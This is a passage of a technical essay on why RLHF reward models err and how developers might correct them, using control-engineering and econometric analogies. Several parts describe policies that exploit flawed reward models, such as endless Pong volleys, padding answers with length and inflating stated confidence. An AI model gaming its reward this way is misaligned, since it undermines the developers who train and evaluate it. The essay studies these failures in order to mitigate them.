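A KL penalty can stop a policy that trains on the frozen line, but not necessarily at the optimum, μ = 2. With s² = 1, the penalised policy settles at μ = 4/β, which is the optimum if β = 2 but twice that if β = 1. With the β of 0.0001 that Wolf and colleagues used, μ would be 40,000.

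All of this depends on the model family being too rigid to fit the true reward. If the developers added an x² term, the model could fit it exactly, and enough ratings from any policy would give the same curve. Neural networks are much more flexible than straight lines, so their errors on unfamiliar responses may come mainly from having too few labels there. Collecting new labels on the current policy's responses helps with both problems. Reweighting old labels can correct for a rigid model, but it doesn't add labels where there are too few.

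### Models that are good enough to design a controller

Engineers who model a system in order to control it also care more about some errors than others. According to Gevers and colleagues, the original argument for using closed-loop data, collected while a controller is running, was about bias. An approximate model must be wrong somewhere, and a closed-loop experiment tends to make it accurate at the frequencies that matter for the new controller. This is close to the argument for refitting a reward model, but the engineers' version rested mostly on heuristics and simulations.

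The firmer result is about a different kind of error, which comes from having a finite amount of noisy data. Hjalmarsson, Gevers and De Bruyne (1996), in *For Model-based Control Design, Closed-loop Identification Gives Better Performance*, isolate this error by assuming that the model family contains the true plant and the true noise. They compare the plant's output under the ideal controller with its output under the controller that the engineer designs from the estimated model. Gevers and colleagues report that, by this measure, a closed-loop experiment is better when the design uses both the plant model and the noise model. The proof also requires the design to depend smoothly on both.

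For two common types of design, the best controller to run during the experiment is the ideal one, which the engineer doesn't have yet. Hjalmarsson and colleagues therefore propose collecting part of the data in open loop, designing a preliminary controller, and collecting the rest with that controller running. They prove that if there is enough data in total, a model fitted to only the second part leads to better control than a model fitted to the same total amount of open-loop data.

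The heated room gives some intuition for why this works. Under the thermostat u = g·y, a fraction b·g − a of any deviation remains after one step, so the ideal setting is g = a/b. Room A has a = −0.9 and b = 1, so its ideal setting is −0.9. Records made at this setting fit a room with a = −1.8 and b = 2 equally well, but confusing the two does no harm because they have the same ideal setting. Records made at g = −0.5 fit both Room A and Room B, whose ideal setting is −0.7, so confusing those two leads to the wrong setting.

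Åström and Wittenmark's self-tuning regulator, from *On Self Tuning Regulators* (1973), is closer to the case of a misspecified reward model. It can reach the right controller while its estimates of the plant stay wrong. Suppose half of each draught lingers in Room A for one step:

y(t+1) = 0.9·y(t) + u(t) + e(t+1) + 0.5·e(t)

The best controller is u = −1.4·y, which leaves only the fresh draught in the temperature. The regulator's model assumes that draughts never linger. The regulator fixes b at a guess, then repeatedly estimates a by least squares and sets g = a/b. Each repetition changes g to g − ρ/b, where ρ is the correlation between successive temperatures. g stops changing when ρ is zero, and among settings that keep the room stable, this happens only at g = −1.4.

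With a correct guess of b = 1, the estimate of a settles at −1.4, although the true value is −0.9. If the fresh draughts have variance 1, control based on this estimate gives the temperature a variance of 1 as well. An engineer who knew the true a but ignored the lingering draughts would choose g = −0.9 and get a variance of 1.25. The biased estimate leads to better control because its error makes up for the missing noise model.

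Åström and Wittenmark show that the regulator has the right properties if its estimates converge, but they do not prove that the estimates will converge. Their result also requires that the controller have enough adjustable terms to represent the best controller, that the engineer know the delay, and that the plant have a stable inverse. In the example, the guess at b must also have the right sign, and it must be more than half the true value or the corrections overshoot. Similarly, a refitted reward model must be flexible enough to get the direction of improvement right near the current policy, and its labels must come mostly from that policy.

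### What happened when developers collected fresh labels

Experiments showed the value of fresh labels before anyone applied RLHF to chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots. Raters compared clips of one to two seconds while the reward model and the agent kept training. In one variant, they instead collected all the comparisons at the start of training.

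That variant performed poorly. Christiano and colleagues report that its reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so they played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. The labels were generated from the game's real score, so human error was not the cause. But the test does not show whether the reward model was too rigid or lacked examples. An untrained Pong player seldom wins a point, so the early clips may have contained little information about scoring.

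Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to language models when the reward model stays fixed. They let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the raters, trained smaller proxy models on its labels, and optimised against the proxies. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score followed

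best-of-N sampling: d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: d·(α − β·log d)

where α and β are fitted constants, and this β is not the penalty weight. Both curves rise and then fall. The straight-line example has the first form exactly. If s² = 1, moving the policy from 0 to μ gives a KL divergence of μ²/2 and changes the average true reward by 4μ − μ², which equals d·(4√2 − 2d).

Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. In the example, too, the penalty only determines how far the policy moves along the curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) extended the analysis to include the amount of preference data. Its law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6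 to 4 billion parameters.

Anthropic and Meta had the resources to keep collecting labels from people. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's Bai and colleagues report that data from their online models contained many more high-quality responses than the original, static dataset. They expected this to help the reward model learn finer distinctions among good answers. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the online models to models trained on the original data. Bai and colleagues' explanation concerns a shortage of labels on good answers, which would limit even a perfectly flexible reward model.

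*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that in such projects, crowdworkers typically talked to the newest model each week and supplied new comparisons. It also reports that Meta began Llama 2's training with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them throughout. In the straight-line example, keeping old data moved the stopping point from 2 to 4. A large neural network may fit both old and new responses, and if it does, keeping the old comparisons does not cause this harm.

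### Reweighting the labels that developers already have

*RLHF Deciphered* calls repeated labelling effective but expensive and time-consuming. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) try to get some of its benefit without new labels or responses.

They begin with an argument that ordinary RLHF is inconsistent. Let θ° be the reward-model parameters with the lowest expected loss on pairs of responses from the starting policy π₀, and let θ* be the parameters with the lowest expected loss on pairs from the current policy π. By definition,

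loss of θ° on π's responses ≥ loss of θ* on π's responses

As the dataset from π₀ grows, the fitted reward model approaches the performance of θ°, but training the policy requires θ*. The policy's updates are then generally wrong too, so training may miss the best policy even with unlimited labels and computing time. In the straight-line example, θ° corresponds to a slope of 4 and θ* to a slope of 4 − 2μ.

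Ackermann and colleagues say that the two losses are typically equal only at the first training step. They are also equal if the family contains the true reward, because the true reward then has the lowest loss on any set of responses. The argument therefore depends on the paper's assumption that the raters' true reward is generally outside the family.

Their remedy is importance weighting. Each comparison in the old dataset receives the weight

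w = [ π(y⁺|x)·π(y⁻|x) ] / [ π₀(y⁺|x)·π₀(y⁻|x) ]

and the new reward model minimises

L(R) = − Σ w·log σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻))

If the current policy is twice as likely as the starting one to write each of the two responses, the comparison gets a weight of four. The probability that the rater prefers y⁺ cancels from the weight's numerator and denominator, as long as raters judge a given pair the same way throughout. Averaged over the old data, the weighted loss equals the ordinary loss on the current policy's responses.

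The paper proves a bound on how far the reweighted model θ̃ falls short of θ*. With probability at least 1 − δ,

loss of θ̃ − loss of θ* ≤ 4W·ℜ + W·C·√(2·ln(2/δ) / N)

N is the number of comparisons, W is the largest possible weight and C is the largest possible loss on one comparison. The Rademacher complexity ℜ measures how well the family can fit random labels. It shrinks as N grows, so the bound goes to zero.

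For language models, the factor W makes the bound useless. Suppose each of two responses has 106 tokens, and the current policy makes every token 5% more likely than the starting policy did. The weight is then 1.05²¹², or about 31,000. With the 278,496 comparisons in the paper's main experiments, δ = 0.05 and C = 4, the second term alone would be more than 600, while a reward model that gave every response the same score would have a loss of 0.69.

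In the experiments, the researchers use a practical approximation, retraining the reward model after every 100,000 training samples instead of after every policy update. Each time, they also make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty and reset the value network, which predicts the score the policy can expect.

In the main task, models summarise Reddit posts. A gold reward model with 8 billion parameters labels the data and measures how often the trained policy's summary beats a reference summary. A second task uses short chatbot requests. The comparison methods are DPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For the largest model, GRPO, a related algorithm, replaces PPO.

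| Task and policy | DPO | PPO or GRPO | One reweighted reward model | Two reweighted reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
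| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The figures for Pythia 1B on summaries are averages of three runs, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for the full method; the other figures come from single runs. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, the 1B model's win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The method took 19% longer than PPO in a timed run. Overall, it clearly improves summaries, with smaller gains on chat.

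### How much of the gain comes from the weights?

The theory is about importance weights, but the weights used in these language-model experiments were almost equal. Raw weights vary so much that a few comparisons would dominate the fit, so the researchers raised each weight to the power η = 0.001. A comparison whose raw weight is a million then counts only 1.4% more than one whose raw weight is 1.

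They also divided by a mixture of the two policies' probabilities instead of π₀'s alone, which caps the ratio at 10 before the exponent applies. After both steps, a comparison's weight can exceed 1 by at most 0.23%. It can fall further below 1 if the current policy has made the comparison extremely unlikely. For example, a raw weight of e⁻¹⁰⁰ becomes about 0.9.

In the straight-line example, weighting with exponent η fits the line as if the responses were centred on η·μ. When the policy has reached μ = 2, an exponent of 0.001 gives a slope of 3.996, while the correct slope is 0. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that for responses of 106 tokens, their exponent is roughly equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the token-by-token ratios, but the geometric mean would need an exponent of 1/106, or about 0.009. With one reweighted reward model and no mixture, the win rate showed no clear trend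 across exponents. It was 74.3% at η = 0.001, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03, compared with 64.4% for PPO.

An ablation on Pythia 1B, with one run for each version, separates some of the other changes:

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the value network reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the new KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, one reweighted reward model | 68.6% |
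| Full method, two reweighted reward models | 71.7% |

Changing the KL reference while keeping the original reward model gave 7.9 of the 12.1 points the full method gained. The first reweighted reward model added only about one more point, well within the variation between runs. The ablation also lacks the most informative control, which would retrain the reward model with all weights equal. Retraining might help even then, because a new network could make different mistakes, and responses the old one overrated would no longer score as highly.

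The best evidence for the weights themselves is a small demonstration in the same paper. The responses are points on a plane, the true reward is a bumpy surface, and the reward model is a network with only four hidden units, so it can't fit the whole surface. With raw weights, the policy came close to the optimum after three rounds, while ordinary PPO got stuck. Importance weighting can work as the theory predicts when the reward model has little capacity and the space of responses is small.

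Later work adds to the doubts about the language-model results. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reset the KL reference repeatedly and never retrained the reward model. On summaries, Pythia 1B's win rate rose from 62.2% to 78.1% with resets. Two of the other three models improved by 8 to 16 points, but Qwen 2.5 1.5B did not improve (82.5% without resets and 82.0% with them). On a chatbot dataset, resets did slightly better than an ordinary KL penalty for one model size and worse for two. The optimiser and tuning differ from those in the 2025 experiments, so the win rates are not directly comparable.

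In theory, if training fully converges each time, k resets with penalty weight β lead to the same policy as no resets with weight β/k. Yet weaker penalties did not match the resets in the 2026 experiments. The researchers suggest that long training between resets moves the policy to flatter regions, where small changes in a response barely affect its score. They argue that the reward model is more accurate there, because if two nearly identical responses get very different scores, at least one score is probably wrong. In a run with Pythia 1B, the reward model's loss on the policy's current responses fell as the gradient shrank.

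They then penalised the size of the gradient directly, without any KL penalty. On the chatbot dataset, the largest model won 59.2% of comparisons, against 52.8% with an ordinary KL penalty. This method reverses the usual approach by steering the policy towards responses that the reward model already scores accurately, rather than changing the reward model. It suits errors that look like narrow spikes. It would not help with the straight line, because the slope is 4 everywhere and a gradient penalty would favour no value of x over any other. The researchers acknowledge that their method could favour regions that are flat but wrong.

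### What no reweighting can supply

Weights can only change how much each existing label counts. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama point out that a language model gives every possible response a probability above zero, so the ratio in the weight is always defined. But a finite dataset may contain no examples of a very unlikely response. If the starting policy writes a certain kind of answer once in a million attempts, a dataset of 278,496 pairs has a 57% chance of containing none. In that case, reweighting the other comparisons can't reveal what raters think of that kind of answer.

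Information loss starts well before that point. A common measure of it is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted comparisons that would give about the same precision. For the straight-line example with s² = 1 and raw weights, it is N·exp(−2μ²). With a thousand comparisons, the effective sample size is about 135 when the policy has moved to μ = 1. At μ = 2, where the policy ought to stop, the formula gives 0.3, so one or two unusual pairs would determine the slope.

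Developers also can't know in advance which responses will matter, because that depends on the reward model's errors. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on the standard result that the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(R/β), where R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With β = 0.05, as in most of the 2025 experiments with Pythia, overrating a response by one point makes it about 485 million times as likely relative to the others.

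*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Casper and colleagues' argument implies that new labels can correct an overrated feature like this more easily than an underrated one, because the policy stops producing responses with the underrated feature. Importance weights make underrating even harder to correct, because they reduce the influence of old comparisons that include those responses. A reward model can therefore be accurate on everything the policy writes and still keep the policy from better answers that it would find only by exploring.

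## Can instrumental variables remove the bias?

In the generosity example, generous users received longer answers and also gave higher ratings, which created a false reward for length. Fresh labels or more varied answers would not remove this error. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend adjusting for user traits such as generosity, but developers can do this only if they have recorded them. An instrumental variable can remove the error even if nobody has measured the trait.

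Suppose y = b·x + v, and the input x is correlated with the disturbance v. An instrument is a third measured quantity, z, and the estimate is

b̂ = cov(z, y) / cov(z, x)

With unlimited data, this misses the true b by cov(z, v) / cov(z, x), so it is consistent under two conditions:

- **Relevance.** z is correlated with x. Otherwise the formula divides by zero.
- **Exclusion.** z is unrelated to the disturbance and affects y only through x.

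Engineers can confirm relevance from records of x and z. Nobody observes v, so they have to argue for exclusion from what they know about where z comes from.

In the room without a delay, where b = 2 and k = 0.5, the dial setting r meets both conditions, and cov(r, y) / cov(r, u) is exactly 2, the same ratio of slopes as in the joint input-output approach. But suppose the person at the dial also feels the draughts, and turns it up by half a unit for every unit of cooling. If the person's other adjustments and the draughts both have variance 1, the estimate converges to 1.33 instead of 2. Ordinary regression would give 1, so the flawed instrument reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

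### How engineers choose instruments

The reference signal is the usual instrument because it comes from outside the loop. A plant with memory has several unknown parameters, and estimating them requires at least as many instruments, so engineers also use delayed copies of the signal or its derivatives.

Instrumental variables can sometimes remove the bias without a record of the reference. In the room with a delay and lingering draughts, ordinary regression converged to 1.36 instead of 2 when the outside signal was small. The heater's power one step earlier, u(t−2), can serve as an instrument for u(t−1). The thermostat set u(t−2) before the draught that still lingers at time t had arrived, so u(t−2) is unrelated to v(t). Its correlation with u(t−1) is about −0.34, because more power warms the room and the thermostat then cuts the power at the next step. The ratio of covariances is again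 exactly 2. If draughts lingered for ten steps, the instrument would have to come from ten steps before u(t−1), and the correlation would be much weaker.

Engineers can also simulate their instruments. In *Instrumental variable methods for continuous-time model identification in closed-loop*, Gilson, Garnier and Van den Hof first fit the plant with ordinary least squares, which gives a biased model. They then simulate the loop without noise, using this model, the known controller and the recorded reference. The simulated input and output resemble the real ones but don't contain the real disturbance, so they can serve as instruments. In a second round, they repeat the simulation with the improved model and filter the signals with an estimate of the noise model.

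The best possible instrument in their analysis requires the true noise model, which engineers don't have. But a mistake in the noise model only makes the instrumental variable estimate less precise and leaves it consistent, while in the direct approach it biases the plant estimate. Gilson and colleagues tested their methods on an unstable plant that can run only under control, using 200 simulated datasets of about 4,000 points with noise as strong as the signal. Both refined methods were more accurate than using the reference's derivatives directly. *Optimal instrumental variable method for closed-loop identification* develops the same approach for discrete-time models, including cases where the controller is unknown.

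Precision depends heavily on the strength of the instrument. For one input and noise that is new at every step, Gilson and colleagues' covariance formula reduces to

variance of b̂ ≈ Var(v) / (N · Var(x) · ρ²)

where N is the number of observations and ρ is the correlation between z and x. An instrument with a correlation of 0.1 needs 100 times as much data as one with a correlation of 1. It also magnifies small violations of exclusion, because the error cov(z, v) / cov(z, x) has the weak correlation in its denominator.

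### Instruments in reinforcement learning

Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the value of a state, which is the total reward an agent can expect from that state onward. On average, a state's value should equal the next reward plus the value of the next state. Choosing values that make the two sides match as closely as possible in the recorded data gives biased estimates when the next state is random.

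Suppose a game begins with a coin toss. Heads leads to a position that pays 2, and tails to one that pays nothing, so the starting position is worth 1. Give the three positions the features φ = 2, 0 and 1 respectively, and estimate value as θ·φ, where the true θ is 1. Each step provides an equation,

reward = θ·(φ − φ′) + noise

where φ′ is the feature of the next position, or 0 at the end of the game. Least squares gives θ = 2/3, however many games one records. The result of the toss enters both the input φ − φ′ and the noise, so the two are correlated.

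Bradtke and Barto (1996), in *Linear Least-Squares Algorithms for Temporal Difference Learning*, took the remedy from the control literature. They used the current feature φ as the instrument, because it cannot depend on a coin that has yet to land. The estimate becomes

θ = Σ φ·reward / Σ φ·(φ − φ′)

which gives 1 in the game. Their method, least-squares temporal-difference learning, extends this to many features and to rewards that count for less the later they arrive.

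In *On Instrumental Variable Regression for Deep Offline Policy Evaluation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared the methods on a chain of 100 states with random movement. From 100,000 recorded steps, the instrumental estimate closely matched the true values, while ordinary least squares was heavily biased. On harder problems, ignoring the correlation caused serious errors when the policy under evaluation was close to the one that had produced the data, but the biased method became competitive when the two policies were far apart, because distribution shift and imperfect models added further errors.

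*Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) uses instruments to train policies that copy an expert's recorded actions. In one example, a pilot tries to fly a quadcopter straight in a persistent wind. A gust pushes the craft left and also affects its next recorded heading, so a policy that copies the records may learn to turn further left whenever it is on the left.

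Their instrument is the previous state, which the latest gust has not yet affected. They developed two algorithms around it:

- **DoubIL** first trains a policy by ordinary copying. Starting from each recorded state, it uses this biased policy and a simulator to generate a new next state. It then trains a second policy to predict the expert's recorded next action from the simulated state, which contains new noise instead of the gust that affected the action.
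- **ResiduIL** needs no simulator. One network learns the policy while an opponent tries to predict the policy's errors from the previous state. If the opponent can find no pattern, the errors are unrelated to the instrument.

In a simulated lunar landing and two simulated walking tasks, both algorithms did better than ordinary copying. With enough data, they nearly matched the expert on the walking tasks. The researchers had added the noise themselves and made each disturbance carry over to the next action, so they knew how far back to look for a valid instrument.

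They also calculated that, in a linear problem, longer-lasting noise requires an instrument from further back in time, which is weaker and loosens their guarantee on the policy's performance. No earlier response to a user is independent of that user's generosity, so earlier responses can't serve as instruments for a reward model.

Swamy and colleagues prove that the difference between the ordinary policy and the instrumental one estimates the average hidden noise in each state. Developers could use a similar comparison to test reward models for endogeneity. If, on a large dataset, a reward model fitted with a valid instrument differed greatly from an ordinary one, that would be evidence of endogeneity.

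### Could sampling randomness serve as an instrument?

A language model chooses each token at random, and the random numbers have nothing to do with the user. Developers can log them. They also know the probability of every response that the policy might have written, which is an advantage that economists rarely have. The random seed itself would be a poor instrument, since seed 42 has no consistent tendency to produce longer answers than seed 41. A better one is the unexpected part of a response's length:

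z = x − average length of the policy's responses in the same conversation

Developers can estimate the average by generating more responses from the same conversation without showing them to anyone.

In the generosity example, x = c + d, where c is the user's generosity. If d comes entirely from sampling, then z = d. The covariance of z with the rating is zero and its covariance with length is 1, so the estimated value of length is correctly zero. Unlike a paired comparison, the instrument needs only one rating per user, so it could work with thumbs-up data.

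Using an instrument does not automatically solve the problem of users who value length differently. In the earlier example, where the policy varied length three times as much for users who liked long answers, the instrumental variable estimate is 0.5 instead of zero, the same as in the paired regression. Dividing each z by its variance in that conversation, calculated from the known probabilities, gives both groups equal weight and returns the estimate to zero.

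A harder problem is that sampling changes every feature of a response at once. Suppose users care about examples and not about length, and each example is worth one point. If each extra unit of length comes with 0.6 more examples on average, the instrumental variables estimate of the value of a unit of length is 0.6 points. This estimate removes the effect of generosity but attributes the value of the examples to length, so a policy trained on it could add padding. Developers could count the examples and use the difference between the actual and expected number as a second instrument, but any feature that users value and developers do not measure causes the same error.

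The exclusion restriction is much easier to defend when the treatment is the whole response, because the random numbers used in sampling can affect the user only through the text. Sampling randomness can therefore be used to estimate how much users prefer one complete response to another, but not how much of that preference is due to length.

### Randomising model versions or raters

Companies often assign users at random to different versions of a model. If version A averages 250 words and a rating of 3.9, and version B averages 200 words and 3.8, the instrumental estimate of the effect of length is 0.1 points per 50 words. Randomisation makes the two groups equally generous in their ratings on average. But the versions probably also differ in accuracy and tone, so the exclusion restriction fails for length. Adding versions helps only slowly, since three versions can separate the effects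 of at most two features. If users choose their own version, the groups may also differ in generosity.

*Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (2021) applies a similar design to people who change their behaviour in response to an assessment rule. It uses successive rules as instruments to estimate how the features people change affect an outcome. This works if the rule affects the outcome only through those features, which is more plausible for a scoring formula than for a new version of a chatbot.

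If a randomly chosen rater judges each answer, the rater's generosity is unrelated to the answer's length, so ordinary regression gives the right slope without an instrument. The rater's identity can't serve as an instrument for the response, because it affects the label directly and so violates the exclusion restriction. The drawback of random assignment is that an outside rater may not know what the original user wanted.

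### Why choices are harder than ratings

Two-stage least squares, the econometric version of the two-stage method used in engineering, works when the rating is a number that depends linearly on the features. The Bradley-Terry model is nonlinear, so applying the same procedure to it can introduce a new error.

Suppose x is how much longer the first response is than the second, and raters gain one point per unit of length. Each rater also has a hidden preference w for one of the two styles, worth 1 if it favours the first response and −1 if it favours the second. The policy anticipates this and writes more in the style the rater likes, so x = z + w, where z is 1 or −1 at random. The chance that the first response wins is

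P(first wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x + w)))

An ordinary reward model that only receives x would estimate the value of length at 1.5 points per unit, which is 0.5 too high. The two-stage procedure replaces x with its prediction, which is z. When z = 1, the first response wins 95% of the time if w = 1 and 27% if w = −1, or 61% overall. That win rate corresponds to a gap of only 0.45 points, so the two-stage estimate is 0.55 below the true value of 1.

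Swamy and colleagues explain that a nonlinear model requires the full distribution of x for each value of z, not just its average. Their algorithms meet that requirement but assume that the hidden noise is added to the output. That assumption fails in the Bradley-Terry example, where the hidden preference is inside the logistic function. They note that without additive noise, an instrument can in general provide only upper and lower bounds.

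With stronger assumptions, we can recover an exact answer. Economists sometimes add a second input, called a control function, which is the part of x that the instrument doesn't predict. Here that part is x − z = w, so a logistic regression on x and x − z gives length its true value of 1. This assumes that the unpredicted part captures all of the hidden preference, which would rarely be true in real data.

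A brief literature search found no reward model trained on human preferences with an instrument. The closest work it found is *Statistical Estimation of Confounded Linear MDPs* (2022), which estimates a linear reward function in two stages when a hidden factor influences the agent's actions. It uses observed numerical rewards, so it avoids the difficulty with choices. *Stochastic Online Instrumental Variable Regression* (2023) studies two-stage least squares on data that arrive one observation at a time, including in the bandit setting, but it also assumes a linear model.

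### A proposed cure for reward hacking

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* proposes curing reward hacking with instrumental variables. Its suggested instrument is a randomly assigned template that constrains the format of a response independently of its content. Apart from the problem with its causal diagram, the proposal assumes that the template affects preferences only through the true quality of the response and not through surface features. The paper doesn't defend this assumption, and the example seems to violate it, because format is a surface feature.

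Suppose a template that adds bullet points improves an answer's true quality by 0.1 units, and each unit of quality raises the rating by one point. If raters also add 0.3 points because they like how bullet points look, the rating rises by 0.4 points. Using the template as an instrument for quality means dividing 0.4 by 0.1, which gives 4 points per unit, four times the true figure. Random templates would be more useful in an ordinary experiment that keeps the content the same and measures how much raters like the format itself.

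The paper simulates reward hacking without an instrument. In the simulation, a hidden variable affects both the quality and the length of a response, but people care only about quality. The reward model receives the length and a noisy measure of quality. Ordinary regression gives length a weight of about 0.53 because length is a second clue to quality, which the model can't measure accurately.

The simulation tries to remove the bias with double machine learning, which subtracts whatever length can predict from both the quality measure and the preference, then estimates the relationship between the remainders. In a linear model, this gives the quality measure the same weight as ordinary regression does. The method doesn't estimate a weight for length, so the reported weight of about zero seems to come from leaving length out of the score.

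An instrument could solve this problem if developers had a second measure of quality whose errors were independent of the first's. They could use the second measure as an instrument for the first, and the estimated weight on length would go to zero. Bradtke and Barto describe the same use of instruments for inputs measured with noise. The errors of two automated graders might not be independent enough, though, especially if both overrate the same kind of answer.

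### Changing one feature directly

Developers who can edit responses don't need an instrument to study a feature such as tone. In causal data augmentation, they add pairs of responses that differ only in a feature they consider irrelevant and train the reward model to score both equally. For tone, they could pair a confident and a hesitant version of each answer without collecting new labels. This assumes that the rewriting changes only the tone and that raters don't care about tone. Developers could check the second assumption by asking raters to compare the two versions.

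*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) instead collects a reason with each comparison. For example, a person might say they prefer one movement because the robot picks up the large box. The method, ReCouPLe, aligns the reward model's representation of the movement with a representation of the reason. The paper reports that this significantly reduced the model's reliance on distracting features. Reasons help when several features always occur together, but they are unlikely to reveal a user's generosity, since users seldom explain a high rating by saying that they rate everything highly.

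A cheaper correction leaves the data alone and subtracts from each score the part that length predicts:

corrected score = R − g·length

where g is the reward model's estimated reliance on length. The correction removes an association, which may not be the same as the causal effect of length. If longer answers are often better because they contain useful details, it can also remove some of the reward for those details.

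### When correcting one bias strengthens another

Even a correction that removes exactly the right amount of bias can have unwanted effects once a policy trains on the corrected scores. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes how removing one false reward can lead a policy to exploit another.

Suppose, for example, that a reward model wrongly gives one point per unit of length and one per unit of confidence. Both features are normally distributed in the starting policy's responses, with variance 1. With a KL penalty of weight 1, training moves the average of each feature by its covariance with the reward. If longer answers contain more hedging, so that length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5, training raises average confidence by 0.5. After developers remove the reward for length, training raises it by 1. The reward for confidence is the same, but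 training no longer rewards longer answers, which tend to be less confident.

The same correction has the opposite effect when the starting policy's longer answers are more confident. At a correlation of 0.5, removing the reward for length reduces the rise in confidence from 1.5 to 1. Testing the reward model on a fixed set of responses can't distinguish these cases, because the difference is in the policy. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no score computed on a fixed test set can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or lowers the true reward, even if the testers know the true reward of every response.

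They demonstrated the problem by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against an 8-billion-parameter reward model, with four runs each at penalties of 0, 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Ability of confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
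| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, and neither did a measure of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the decline. Lamparth and colleagues attribute the decline to the policy pursuing the reward for confidence instead of length, but a penalty on length may also have removed hedges and useful reasoning directly. Training with the length penalty and no reward model would help separate these explanations. The researchers also chose the size of the penalty instead of estimating how much the reward model relied on length, so the largest penalty may have overcorrected.

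Their tests of a published length correction show how a fixed test set can hide a failure. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. Those correlations pooled responses to different prompts, but a policy or a best-of-N procedure chooses among responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, four of the five models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and three of those four had a stronger correlation with length than they had before it. On mathematics problems, the correction reduced best-of-N accuracy by 3.6 points for one of the models.

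Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. None reported enough evidence to show that it had removed one bias without strengthening another. Twelve reported that the trained policy had improved, but not what happened to a stated set of other biases.

An instrument would not avoid this problem. Even if developers used one to find that length was worthless, and removed the reward for it, the policy could still exploit the reward model's other errors. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing any correction by optimising at least two different starting policies against the corrected reward model, then checking the responses for accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy.

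## Does repeated retraining correct the errors or entrench them?

Each correction to a reward model changes the policy, which then generates the responses used for the next correction. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of such sequences in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

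### When retraining settles down

Let φ be a model's parameters, and let D(φ) be the distribution of data that results when people act on that model. The performative risk is

PR(φ) = average loss of φ on data from D(φ)

Developers usually respond to shifting data by retraining. They collect data from D(φ), fit the best model to the data, deploy that model and repeat. A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model, and performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

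Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the model retraining settles on can differ from the one with the lowest performative risk. Suppose x is 1 or −1, the model predicts a 1/2 + φ·x chance of heads, and the true chance is 1/2 + (0.1 + 0.3·φ)·x, so a more extreme prediction makes the coin more biased. Each round of retraining replaces φ with 0.1 + 0.3·φ, and φ settles at about 0.14. The performative risk is lowest at φ = 0.25. When x is 1, that model predicts a 75% chance of heads, but the true chance is only 67.5%. Its risk is still lower because the exaggerated prediction makes the coin easier to predict, and this outweighs the error.

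The paper's main theorem states that retraining converges quickly to a stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curving upwards at least as sharply as some parabola) and a small change in the model causes only a small enough change in the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. A second theorem guarantees that stable and optimal points lie close together if the loss is strongly convex and neither the loss nor the data change too abruptly.

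Without such conditions, the gap can be large. In general, neither stability nor optimality implies the other, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes. In *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic therefore proposed minimising the performative risk directly, and found conditions under which that risk is convex.

### A policy that climbs past the best response

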